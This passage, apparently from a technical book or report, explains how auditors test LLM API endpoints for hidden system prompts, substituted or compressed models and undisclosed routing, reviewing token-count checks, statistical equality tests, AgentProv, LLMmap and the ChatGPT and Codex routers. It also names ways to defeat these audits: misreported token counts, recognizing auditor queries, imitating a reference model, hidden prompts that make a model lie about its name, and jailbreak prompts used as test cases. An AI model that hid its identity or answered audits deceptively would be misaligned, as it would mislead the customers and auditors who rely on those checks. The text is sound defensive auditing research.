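A separate system, Stability Monitor, uses the same prompts for every endpoint. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes how it makes 800 short requests per check, converts the replies into vectors and compares them with a baseline. It combines evidence from successive checks before reporting a change. In controlled tests, it detected a new model, a compressed model and new server software at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6. The paper lists system prompts among the causes of instability,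 but its validation tests don't include a prompt edit either.

Unlike the 2025 study, Stability Monitor had a provider confirm a change it detected. In December 2025, it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, whose team explained that a machine had failed and that they had switched to another hardware supplier. The model's weights and prompt may have stayed the same.

Changelogs could help auditors separate announced changes from silent ones, but many are incomplete. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. Eight publish release notes, which cover launches and prices more reliably than changes in the behavior of existing models. The same name may also refer to different models over time. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in 19 months, so an alarm on that endpoint could reflect an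 announced update.

Auditors may also face legal obstacles. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms that ban benchmarking or restrict competing uses broadly enough to discourage it. Cohere, which had one of the highest transparency scores, explicitly prohibits using its service for benchmarking.

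## Telling a hidden prompt from a substituted model

Suppose Tallybook moves its help assistant to an open-weight model hosted by a cheaper provider. Tallybook also runs its own copy of the model, and the two give noticeably different replies. The provider may be saving money by serving a smaller model, or it may be serving the right model but adding its own instructions at the start of the prompt. Tallybook would probably leave the provider over a smaller model, but it might only need to ask about added instructions.

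### Counting tokens

Providers charge for input tokens, so their APIs usually report how many each request used. For an open-weight model, anyone can work out the expected number with the public chat template and tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). If a message should take 12 tokens, including the template's markers, and the provider bills for 37, the request contained 25 extra tokens.

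Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, made this comparison for 75 OpenRouter endpoints. They sent each one several short messages, three times each. On the two most realistic messages, 44% of the endpoints departed from the official template's count. Only nine had a constant surplus:

| Extra tokens | Models |
|---|---|
| 25 | Llama 3.2 3B |
| 12 | Mixtral 8x22B |
| 7 | Gemma 3n E4B |
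| 6 | Hunyuan A13B |
| 1 | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 14B, GLM-4.5V |

The 44% covers every kind of mismatch, including token counts that are too low, vary between identical requests or depend on the message, so it is not a rate of hidden prompts. A hidden prompt with fixed wording would add the same number of tokens each time. A low count may only mean that the provider uses a shorter template, and a count that varies between identical requests may only mean that the requests reached servers with different settings.

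Even a count of nine may be too high. A single extra token could be a space or a marker, but not an instruction. The largest surplus, 25 tokens, may be only the knowledge cutoff and date that Llama 3.2's official template puts at the start of every conversation. With its markers, this block also takes 25 tokens in Llama's tokenizer. Wang and colleagues left it out of their own count because providers may legitimately omit it, so a provider that kept it would show a surplus. This explanation is an inference, because the scan recorded only the number of extra tokens.

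A matching count doesn't rule out a hidden prompt either, because a provider could replace the date block with an instruction of the same length or leave its own text out of the billed count.

### Comparing the counts of two endpoints

The tokenizer of a closed model may not be public, but an auditor can still compare two endpoints. If both use the same tokenizer and each adds a fixed text, the user's message cancels out:

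count A − count B = tokens added by A − tokens added by B

The difference in token counts should then be the same for every message, however long. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) applied this to Ox Alpha, a model that appeared on OpenRouter in August 2026 without a developer's name. Ox Alpha's reported token count was exactly 75 higher than that of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on short questions and on long texts in Chinese and English. Three days later, Zhipu revealed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash, a new model in the same family.

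Xi then compared the saved token counts with those of the public GLM-5.3-Flash and found the same gap of 75. The extra tokens therefore seem to have come from the anonymous service, which suggests that it added a hidden prompt to a model that has since been identified. The prompt may have told the model to keep its identity secret, but no one can tell that from the count.

Testing only short messages would have been misleading, because another company's model, Step 3.7 Flash, also differed from Ox Alpha by 75 tokens on the short questions. Over a fuller set of 20 messages, the gap ranged from 69 to 77 tokens.

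A varying gap doesn't prove that two models are unrelated, because a developer may change the tokenizer or template between versions. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) set a threshold that perfectly separated 12 pairs of endpoints into related and unrelated models. Of 12 new pairs, only six returned enough data to test the threshold, and it correctly classified just two of the four related pairs among them.

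### Comparing the text of replies

Model Equality Testing, which Chauvin and colleagues had compared with logprob tracking, uses the replies themselves. An auditor collects replies to the same prompts from the API and from a reference, and then measures how similar they are. The version that Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, found most effective counts the positions at which two replies have the same character. "In 2025" and "In 2026" match at six of their seven positions. The test statistic combines three averages:

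D = similarity within the reference's replies + similarity within the API's replies − 2 × similarity between the two sets

If the same model wrote both sets, a reply should resemble the other set as much as its own, and D should be close to zero. The auditor can get a p-value by shuffling the labels, as in Tallybook's word-count test. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models.

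In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision model and a version that stores each parameter in half the space. They flagged eleven endpoints, including all of Perplexity's. On one set of prompts, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

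Gao and colleagues also checked that their templates gave the same token counts as the providers reported. The default Llama 3.1 template, which includes a date line, did not match, so they used the older Llama 3 template, which did. The matching counts make an added prompt a less likely explanation for the 11 failures, provided the companies reported their counts honestly. The test does not identify the cause.

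Position-by-position comparison is also sensitive to trivial changes. If one endpoint puts a space before "In 2026" and the other does not, the two replies match at no position. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with Model Equality Testing on a Mistral model at Hugging Face. The endpoint left out an opening space, and the test flagged it in every repetition. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged it in 21% of repetitions.

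### Ranking one reply among a hundred

The rank test that Zhu and colleagues developed needs only one API reply per question. The auditor takes 100 ordinary questions from real conversations and collects 100 replies to each from the reference. Each reply gets a score for how surprising its words are to the reference model. (For every token, the auditor notes its rank in the model's list of likely next tokens, and then averages the logarithms of these ranks.) The API's reply to a question then gets a position among the 100:

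r = (reference replies with a lower score + U × replies with the same score) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 37 reference replies have lower scores and none are tied, r is 0.37. When the API serves the same model under the same conditions, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about 10 of the 100 r values should land in each tenth of that range. If 40 land in the top tenth, the API's replies contain many words that are improbable under the reference model. A Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the r values depart from an even spread and gives a p-value.

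The missing space barely affected the rank test, which flagged the Mistral endpoint in 19% of repetitions. Both the rank test and Model Equality Testing detected a difference from the reference in Llama 3.2 3B at two providers, Nebius and Novita.

### How an honest provider can fail

Both tests compare the distribution of the API's replies with the reference's, and a hidden prompt can change that distribution even if the provider serves the model it advertises. The tests would then correctly detect a difference, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude from it that the provider had substituted another model.

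Zhu and colleagues treat hidden prompts as something an audit should detect. They gave two models three *jailbreak* prompts, which tell a model to ignore its safety rules, and the rank test reliably detected all three. The test is useful to an auditor who wants to detect any departure from the advertised service, but its result doesn't show whether the provider added a prompt, compressed the model or replaced it.

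### Which tool the model picks

Wang and colleagues looked for a behavior that depends more on the model's training than on its prompt. Their test, AgentProv, gives a model several tools that do the same job and records which one it calls. For example, a request to schedule a team meeting comes with four calendar tools with identical descriptions. A short added prompt may change how the model words its reply, but it should be less likely to change which tool the model picks.

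The full test uses 20 situations with 50 requests each, at a cost of less than a dollar. It shuffles the order of the tools and counts a missing or faulty tool call as an outcome of its own. The statistic adds up the squared differences in how often each option occurs:

T = Σ (a_i − b_i)²

Here a_i and b_i are the shares of all requests to the reference and the suspect endpoint that end in option i. In this invented example, there is only one situation:

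| Tool | Reference | Suspect endpoint | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| create_event | 30 of 50 (0.60) | 10 of 50 (0.20) | 0.16 |
| schedule_meeting | 15 of 50 (0.30) | 30 of 50 (0.60) | 0.09 |
| add_event | 5 of 50 (0.10) | 10 of 50 (0.20) | 0.01 |
| book_calendar_event | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 |

T is 0.26. It would average about 0.025 in a permutation test with 1,000 random splits of the 100 choices, so the distribution of the endpoint's choices clearly differs from the reference's.

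Wang and colleagues compared all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models, and AgentProv, Model Equality Testing and the rank test each told the two models apart every time. When both sets of answers came from the same model, AgentProv and Model Equality Testing raised no false alarms in 36 comparisons, and the rank test raised two. AgentProv's main advantage must therefore come from how it handles hidden prompts.

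### False alarms in 15 trials

Wang and colleagues tested five small open-weight models, changing only the system message. They compared each model without a system message to the same model with one of three messages, which were a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Because the model never changed, every alarm for substitution was a false positive.

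| Test | Single space | Short sentence | 50-token prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Rank test | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| AgentProv | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 15 (7%) |

Fifteen trials are too few to establish these rates precisely. The 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples, is 1% to 30% for AgentProv, 30% to 75% for the rank test, and 42% to 85% for Model Equality Testing. These ranges are too narrow, because the trials use the same five models three times each. If we count by model instead, AgentProv raised a false alarm for one of five, and the interval widens to 4% to 62%.

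The ranking of the tests by false alarms is better supported than their false-alarm rates. AgentProv raised fewer false alarms than the rank test on all five models and fewer than Model Equality Testing on four. On the fifth, neither AgentProv nor Model Equality Testing raised any.

Two other prompts caused more trouble when Wang and colleagues tried them on six models, four of which were also in the first experiment. AgentProv raised no false alarms with a general safety policy, but it raised two with the instructions of an agent framework, which ask for exactly one well-formed tool call. The rank test flagged all six models under both prompts, and Model Equality Testing flagged four under each. AgentProv is meant for products that use tools, so its weakness with agent instructions matters more than its overall false-alarm rate of 1 in 15 suggests.

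AgentProv can also miss changes an auditor would want to find. When Wang and colleagues compressed two models to 4 bits per parameter, both text-based tests flagged both models, but AgentProv flagged only one. An endpoint that fails the text tests and passes AgentProv may therefore have a hidden prompt or a compressed model.

### Nine endpoints with no known answer

Wang and colleagues then ran all three tests on nine OpenRouter endpoints. Nobody outside the providers knows what these endpoints were serving, so the results show where the tests disagree but not which test is right.

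| Endpoint | Extra tokens | Model Equality Testing | Rank test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25 | Different | Different | Different |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 7 | Different | Same | Same |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | Different | Different | Same |
| Qwen3 14B | 1 | Different | Different | Same |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | Different | Different | Same |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | Same | Different | Same |
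| Qwen3 8B | None | Different | Different | Same |
| Gemma 3 4B | None | Different | Same | Same |
| Mistral Nemo | None | Different | Different | Different |

("Same" means only that the test found no significant difference.)

Wang and colleagues suggest that hidden prompts explain why Model Equality Testing flagged endpoints that AgentProv passed. The token counts give this little support. The tests disagreed in this way on four of the five endpoints with extra tokens and two of the four without, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the four endpoints with extra tokens where the tests disagreed, three had only one extra token, too little for an instruction. However, in the controlled experiment, even a single space could trigger Model Equality Testing.

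For Llama 3.2 3B, they suggest that the hidden text was long enough to affect its choice of tools. That is possible, but the 50-token prompt changed the tool choices of only one model in five. If the extra 25 tokens were just the standard date block, a different or compressed model would be at least as good an explanation.

An auditor could test such explanations by adding the suspected text to the reference model's prompts and repeating the comparison. If Tallybook added the date block to the prompts for its own copy of Llama 3.2 3B and the differences disappeared, it would have little reason to suspect a substitution. If they remained, the date alone would not explain them.

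### Identifying the model directly

An auditor can try to identify the model and the prompt separately, rather than only testing whether two sets of replies differ. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had a chatbot hold ordinary conversations with six models across 40 system prompts. A classifier based on style and wording identified the model with 98% accuracy.

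Telling whether two conversations came from agents with the same system prompt was harder. With prompts the system had never seen, its AUC was 0.77 for one pair of conversations and 0.94 with 50 conversations per agent. The 98% accuracy applies to a choice among six known models. White and colleagues kept training and test prompts separate for prompt matching but not for identifying models, so the accuracy might be lower with an unfamiliar prompt.

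*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to check for substitution by services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without disclosing where their answers come from. It identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Zhang and colleagues tested only three of the services, all popular ones, with eight models each, and 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.8%) failed an identity check.

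The check used LLMmap, a program that sends a set of questions and finds the model in its database whose answers are most similar. These are the 11 mismatches:

| Model the reseller advertised | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
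| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier DeepSeek-V3 | 1 |

The first six endpoints matched weaker models, as expected from a reseller trying to save money. The other five matched models closely related to the advertised one, some of them more capable than it. A reseller has no obvious reason to give GPT-5 to customers who paid for GPT-5 mini, so LLMmap may have confused similar models in some of these cases.

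It is also unclear whether the two GPT-5 endpoints were running GLM-4-9B, the small open-weight model that LLMmap matched them to. They scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a competition math test, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that small should have fallen much further behind. LLMmap always names the nearest model in its database, even if nothing is very close, and both endpoints were much further from their match than the official GPT-5 was from its own. They may have been running a strong model missing from the database, or GPT-5 with a prompt that changed its style.

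Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on six endpoints they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. But none of the honest endpoints had a hidden prompt. A version of LLMmap adapted by Wang and colleagues raised three false alarms in the 15 trials with unchanged models.

An endpoint can also serve the right model badly. All three resellers passed the identity check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through their APIs, compared with 83.8% through Google's. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced or turned off the model's reasoning. For a customer, such a loss of accuracy could be worse than a substitution that hardly affects the answers.

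### What defeats these tests

All the comparison tests need a trusted reference. An auditor checking a reseller of a closed model can use the developer's own API. Wang and colleagues did this for nine OpenAI models, and AgentProv found no difference between OpenAI's API and OpenRouter. But if OpenAI itself served a different model from the one it advertised, outsiders would have no authentic copy to compare it with. They could save replies and look for later changes, but the saved replies might already have come from the wrong model.

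Token counts are reliable only if the provider reports them honestly. Xi set up an endpoint that served a Kimi model but reported the token counts of a GLM model, and it passed the count test as GLM. Asking the model for its name revealed the substitution because it answered Kimi, but a hidden prompt could have told it to give another name. Some endpoints don't report a count at all. In Chen's second set of tests, 157 successful replies came without one.

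Providers can also misreport the length of a reply, since the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A provider could bill "Morocco" as three tokens when the model produced it as one. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a test that detected such overbilling within about 70 replies, while limiting the risk of a false accusation to 5%. But the auditor needs the model's next-token probabilities, and the test doesn't check the input token count, which is where a hidden prompt would appear.

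A provider that recognizes an auditor's questions can answer them with the real model and use a cheaper one for everyone else. Model Equality Testing is vulnerable to this because it repeats the same unusual requests, such as continuing a fragment of a Wikipedia article. The rank test sends ordinary questions once each, which makes them harder to spot.

AgentProv's questions look like normal tool requests, but a provider that knew them could copy the reference model's answers. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to imitate a larger one on 48 of the test's situations. It passed on those 48 but failed on 12 new ones, so auditors would need to keep some questions private and replace them regularly. New questions help less against a provider that serves the real model for a random share of requests, because the auditor's sample will contain many genuine replies.

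## Routers that choose which model answers

A company can also openly send some requests to a different model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered several models in ChatGPT, and a router chose between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, a fast model answered most questions and a slower reasoning model answered the harder ones. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model handled further requests.

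OpenAI kept training the router on measured correctness and on users' behavior, such as which replies they preferred and when they switched models. The same question could therefore go to a different model a month later, even if none of the models had changed. Developers could call the reasoning model directly in the API, so a researcher who tested GPT-5 there might not be testing the model that answered most people in ChatGPT.

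The router failed almost immediately. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced on August 8, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been down for part of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He promised to change how the router made decisions and to make it clearer which model was answering. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) described these promises as a response to users' complaints. Users had correctly noticed poor answers but could not tell whether the router or the model was at fault.

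### Emotional conversations

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025), OpenAI announced a second use for the router. It planned to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had selected, because reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests.

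In late September, paying users complained that ChatGPT was moving their conversations away from the model they had chosen, often GPT-4o, without notice. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quoted one user who called the model menu "basically UI theater". In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user's own account of the episode, lex-au wrote that someone had found the name "gpt-5-chat-safety" in the app's technical data on September 27.

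Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the next day that OpenAI was testing a safety router. He said the router worked on one message at a time, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder pointed out was broader than the acute distress in OpenAI's announcement. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* reported that the model could change without the user noticing.

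OpenAI disclosed the general plan but didn't tell users when it applied to them. Asking the chatbot is a poor substitute for a notice because users must first suspect a switch.

OpenAI soon changed the destination too. It wrote in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (October 2025) that sensitive messages would go to GPT-5 Instant, a fast model, if the user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model. Anyone who had learned to spot the switch by a long pause before the reply would then have missed it.

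### A reroute that appears in the logs

Codex has had a similar router for suspected hacking. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers checked requests to GPT-5.3-Codex for suspicious activity and sent high-risk ones to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyberattacks. OpenAI expected this to affect very little traffic.

In February 2026, a Codex subscriber noticed that the agent had become slower and felt different in the afternoon. The subscriber turned on logging and found "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the response's model field (*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, 2026). By April, Codex also displayed a notice, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026). Vaughan found that ordinary development work often triggered the classifier, and that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests.

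In the API, OpenAI's policy was instead to return an error once suspicious activity passed a threshold, according to a user who quoted the policy in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. An error interrupts developers' work, but they can't mistake it for an answer from the advertised model.

### ChatGPT's rules in late 2026

OpenAI gradually left more of the choice of model to users. On December 11, 2025, it stopped automatically sending free and Go users' harder questions to a reasoning model, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. In March 2026, it moved automatic switching into a settings menu, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*. Automatic switching was still available with GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* warned that the app might not show a switch from Instant to Thinking if the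 reasoning was brief.

These are the main rules in OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help article from October 2026:

| Situation | What ChatGPT does |
|---|---|
| A free or Go user asks a question | GPT-5.6 Luna answers, even if the user selects Think |
| A Plus or Pro user asks Instant a hard question | It does not switch to more thinking, even if the user asks it to "think harder" |
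| A Business user asks Instant a hard question | It may think for longer, depending on a setting |
| A user reaches a limit on thinking | It may continue with another available model |
| A subscriber to the $200 plan uses up the week's GPT-6 Pro allowance | It switches to GPT-5.6 Thinking at the Medium level |
| A message raises a safety concern | It can switch automatically |

For subscribers who select GPT-6, GPT-6 Sol now powers every level from Instant to Extra High. OpenAI already planned to combine its models this way when it launched GPT-5. Because fast and slow answers now come from the same model, the choice between them is less of a problem for auditors, but usage limits and safety measures can still switch the user to another model.

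OpenAI later removed the whole paragraph containing the sentence about safety from the article, including the rule that Instant doesn't switch for Plus and Pro users. Because the edit wasn't limited to the safety sentence, it isn't good evidence that the switching has ended.

Some fallback models never appear in the menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for April 9, 2026 announced one, GPT-5.3 Instant Mini, which took over when users reached their limit for GPT-5.3 Instant. An employer can also affect which model answers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models limits* describes a setting that let administrators send the router's reasoning requests to a smaller model, Thinking mini. Two people who asked the same question with the same visible selection could therefore get different models because of where they worked.

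In September 2026, OpenAI stopped using a smaller voice model as a fallback for Plus and Pro users who reached their limit. It has also made the remaining switches harder to notice by style alone. *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* describes bringing the tone of Instant and Thinking closer together so that moving between them doesn't feel like a change of mode.

These rules apply only to ChatGPT, and are no guide to how Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini choose a model.

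### A small share of the traffic

The tests for full substitution compare two sets of replies that each come from one source. With a router, the suspect set is a mixture. If a share π of requests goes to a substitute, the probability of any particular reply is

p(reply) = (1 − π) × p(reply from the advertised model) + π × p(reply from the substitute)

Suppose the advertised model's answers differ from its own earlier answers 4% of the time, and the substitute's answers differ from them 54% of the time. Sending every request to the substitute would raise the mismatch rate by 50 percentage points, but sending 10% of requests would raise it by only 5 points, and sending 1% by half a point. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes roughly 100 times as many questions.

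Asking more questions doesn't help an auditor detect routing if none of them are the kind the router redirects. Suppose 2% of messages to a chatbot concern distress and its router sends half of those to a different model. Then 1% of all traffic is rerouted, but an auditor who asks a thousand algebra questions could see no rerouting.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

One way to detect partial routing uses facts that a model only just knows. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, observed that most models agree on common facts, while a model asked about something very obscure may give a different answer each time. On questions between these extremes, one model keeps giving the same answer while others often give a different one. For example, a model might always give 1887 as the opening year of some minor railway station. The test works even if that year is wrong.

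To build a set of questions, the auditor has the reference model propose obscure names, each with a number attached. The auditor then asks about every item under several prompts and settings, and keeps only those for which all the answers agree. Another round measures how often the reference model still disagrees with itself. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this was 1.3% of 224 questions, or about three. To be cautious, the method uses the 99% upper confidence bound on that rate, about 4.4%. An endpoint fails if the chance of at least as many mismatches as it produced would be below 5% at that higher rate. With 224 usable answers, an endpoint fails at 16 mismatches.

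The method detected all 155 substitutions by a model of similar or lower price and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of honest endpoints. Added prompts had caused many false alarms in other tests, so Fang and colleagues also gave five models different roles, temperatures and supporting documents. The method raised no false alarms in 30 of these trials, while Model Equality Testing raised 29.

For partial routing, they grouped up to ten questions into each request and repeated the whole audit twice. For each group, they checked whether the suspect endpoint had more mismatches than the reference. They then tested whether "more" outnumbered "fewer" by too much for chance. The results come from eight pairs of models:

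| Substitute | Routed share needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|
| A model of the same class | 22% to 55%, depending on the pair |
| A budget model | 15% to 34%, depending on the pair |

Budget models were easier to detect, presumably because they know fewer of the same obscure facts. But these percentages are high enough that, even in the best case, a reseller that diverted one request in ten would have a better than 5% chance of passing. The tests were also simulations that mixed saved replies at random.

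The same mismatches give an estimate of the routed share:

π = (suspect's mismatch rate − reference's rate) / (substitute's rate − reference's rate)

In a test of real resellers, an endpoint advertised as Claude Opus 4.6 gave mismatched answers to 19.7% of questions, compared with 4.3% for the reference. If the reseller sent some questions to a substitute model with a mismatch rate of 50%, the share sent there would be (19.7 − 4.3) / (50 − 4.3), or 34%. If the substitute matched more closely, with a rate of 30%, the share would be 60%. Both rates are assumptions, because nobody outside the reseller knows what the substitute was, or whether there was one. An unusual configuration of the right model might also produce the 19.7% rate.

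The method flagged seven of the 28 endpoints in the main group, and six of those seven advertised Claude models. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheaper version failed on five of these platforms, and the more expensive version failed on one. That pattern fits cost-cutting by resellers, though it doesn't establish how they cut costs.

### Random numbers and the routed share

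Another method asks for random output. Language models are bad at being random, and each has its own habits. Suppose Tallybook asks for a random number from 1 to 10. The advertised model gives 7 in 60% of replies and a cheaper model gives it in 10%. Tallybook sends 300 requests to a suspect endpoint and gets 150 sevens, so

0.50 = 0.60 × (1 − π) + 0.10 × π

and π is 0.20. Chance variation in 300 replies gives the 50% a margin of error of about 5.7 points. Each point of difference in the sevens corresponds to two points of routing, so the estimate is 20% give or take 11 points, or between 9% and 31%.

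This margin is valid if Tallybook decides in advance to stop at 300. If it recalculates after every reply and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero, it has hundreds of chances to accuse an honest provider. *SLICE* (Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron, 2026) solves this with a method that allows checking after every reply. The method starts with a list of possible shares and treats each as a hypothesis to rule out.

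For every real reply, the auditor simulates ten replies from a mixture with the candidate share. All eleven get a score, which is higher if the reply is more likely under the current best estimate than under the candidate. The evidence against the candidate is

e = 11 × real reply's score / sum of all eleven scores

If the real reply scores 2 and the ten simulated ones score 1 each, e is 22/12, or 1.83. The auditor multiplies the e values as replies arrive and rules out the candidate share when the product reaches 10. Four replies like this one would be enough, since 1.83⁴ is about 11. If the candidate share is correct, the product has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, no matter how often the auditor checks.

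Cortinovis and colleagues tested this by mixing real replies from two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. One prompt was a request for eight random digits. They built 200 sequences of 300 replies for each combination of prompt and routed share (0%, 10% or 30%). With a 10% share, their method wrongly excluded the true value in fewer than 10% of sequences. The ordinary interval from an earlier method, IRIS, exceeded that error rate when they checked it continuously.

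Unlike most auditors, theirs could sample from both models and knew which one was the substitute. The guarantee also requires the simulated replies to come from the same conditions as the real ones, and a hidden prompt could make those conditions differ. When Fang and colleagues ran IRIS on honest endpoints with added roles and other changed settings, it raised false alarms in 6 of 30 trials. Obscure facts therefore look like the safer basis for testing an endpoint with unknown instructions.

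### How commercial routers decide

Both methods assume that every request is equally likely to be sent to a different model. Commercial routers instead choose a model based on the request, usually to save money by giving a cheaper model whatever it can handle.

Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested routers from six developers in 14 settings with 800 questions, covering subjects such as math, coding and office work. For each setting, they calculated how accurate a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would be at the same cost. No router did better:

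| Developer | Best setting, compared with random choice | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | −1.0 points | (only one setting) |
| Nadir | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| OpenRouter | −2.0 | −8.8 |
| Microsoft Azure | −2.2 | −8.4 |
| Not Diamond | −4.1 | −8.8 |
| Orca | −10.5 | (only one setting) |

The difference for vLLM's router is small enough to be chance, but the researchers had fitted that router to their own training data. Some routers didn't offer Gemini 3.7 Flash, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only the models available to each router, and the routers still didn't do better. The questions were single requests, mostly with answers that a program could check, so the result may not apply to long conversations.

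The routers' choice of model depended little on how hard the question was. On a scale where 1 means that harder questions always go to more capable models and 0 means no relationship, none scored above 0.20. In five settings, questions that needed longer answers tended to go to cheaper models, even though they were usually harder. Most routers sent nearly all the questions from one source to the same model.

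Wang and colleagues argue that the usual goal of getting the most correct answers for the money encourages this behavior. Suppose a strong model solves 99% of easy questions, 73% of moderate ones and 5% of very hard ones, while a weak model solves 95%, 27% and 1%. Paying for the strong model gains 46 percentage points on the moderate questions but only 4 on the very hard ones. A router that spends money efficiently may therefore leave the hardest questions to the weak model. The researchers' own router, which does send harder questions to the stronger model, didn't beat random choice either.

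The router's sorting by subject matters most to an auditor, because a test made up entirely of math questions might reach only one of the service's models.

The subject of a message can affect which model answers it, even if nobody wrote a rule about that subject. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, ran 1.7 million real chat requests through open routers. One of them, RouteLLM, had learned from human preferences when to use a strong model, and Chen set it to do so for half of requests. It sent messages about harassment and self-harm to the strong model 19 percentage points less often than other messages of similar length, and sexual content 10 points more often. Chen calculated the 19-point figure after seeing the data, to exclude repeated prompts, but the planned analysis gave larger gaps of 24 to 32 points.

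A second open router, notdiamond-0001, also sent harassment messages to the strong model less often. Its gap for self-harm messages could be due to chance once Chen excluded repeated prompts. ChatGPT uses a different router, with a safety rule that was supposed to give such messages more careful treatment, so an auditor can't assume in advance whether a router will switch them to a stronger or weaker model.

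Chen's main concern was privacy, since a record of which model answered can reveal what a person asked about. At least six of the eleven systems Chen surveyed can log the model for each request without storing the request's text. With one of these systems, an operator such as Tallybook could count how often each model answered its customers, provided the log was accurate, but a ChatGPT user has no comparable log.

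### A paired test for sensitive topics

An audit of obscure facts would almost never trigger a safety router, because a question such as what year a railway station opened shows no sign of distress. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that routing by content can make their estimates unrepresentative of a service's traffic. An auditor could test for such routing by adding the same factual question to two different messages, one beginning "I've been crying all day" and the other "I've been gardening all day".

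As in the paired audit of Tallybook's refund advice, the auditor would send 200 such pairs in random order, here comparing the answers with those the reference gave. The baseline comes from sending the same pairs to the model without a router. These results are invented:

| | Mismatches after gardening | Mismatches after distress |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with a router | 4% | 28% |
| Same model without a router | 4% | 8% |

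Distress raises the mismatch rate by 24 percentage points with the router and 4 without it, so the router's effect is about 20 points, with a margin of error of about 8. If the safety model had a mismatch rate of 48% on the distressed messages, the routed share of those messages would be (28 − 8) / (48 − 8), or 50%. Calculating the routed share of all traffic would still require knowing how many users send such messages.

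The bottom row would be hard to fill in for ChatGPT, because the API doesn't include the app's system prompt and may not offer exactly the same model. The app could also respond to distress by adding an instruction to the prompt instead of changing the model. Fang's questions still worked with added roles such as customer support and medical triage, so an added instruction is less likely to explain a 20-point gap, but nobody has tested the questions with crisis messages.

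The auditor should also spread the messages over several accounts. If a company reroutes everything from an account after repeated flags, as OpenAI could in Codex, the gardening messages would start going to the substitute too. The difference between the two columns would then shrink, even though the company was rerouting more messages.

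## Published prompts, legal duties and proof of what was served

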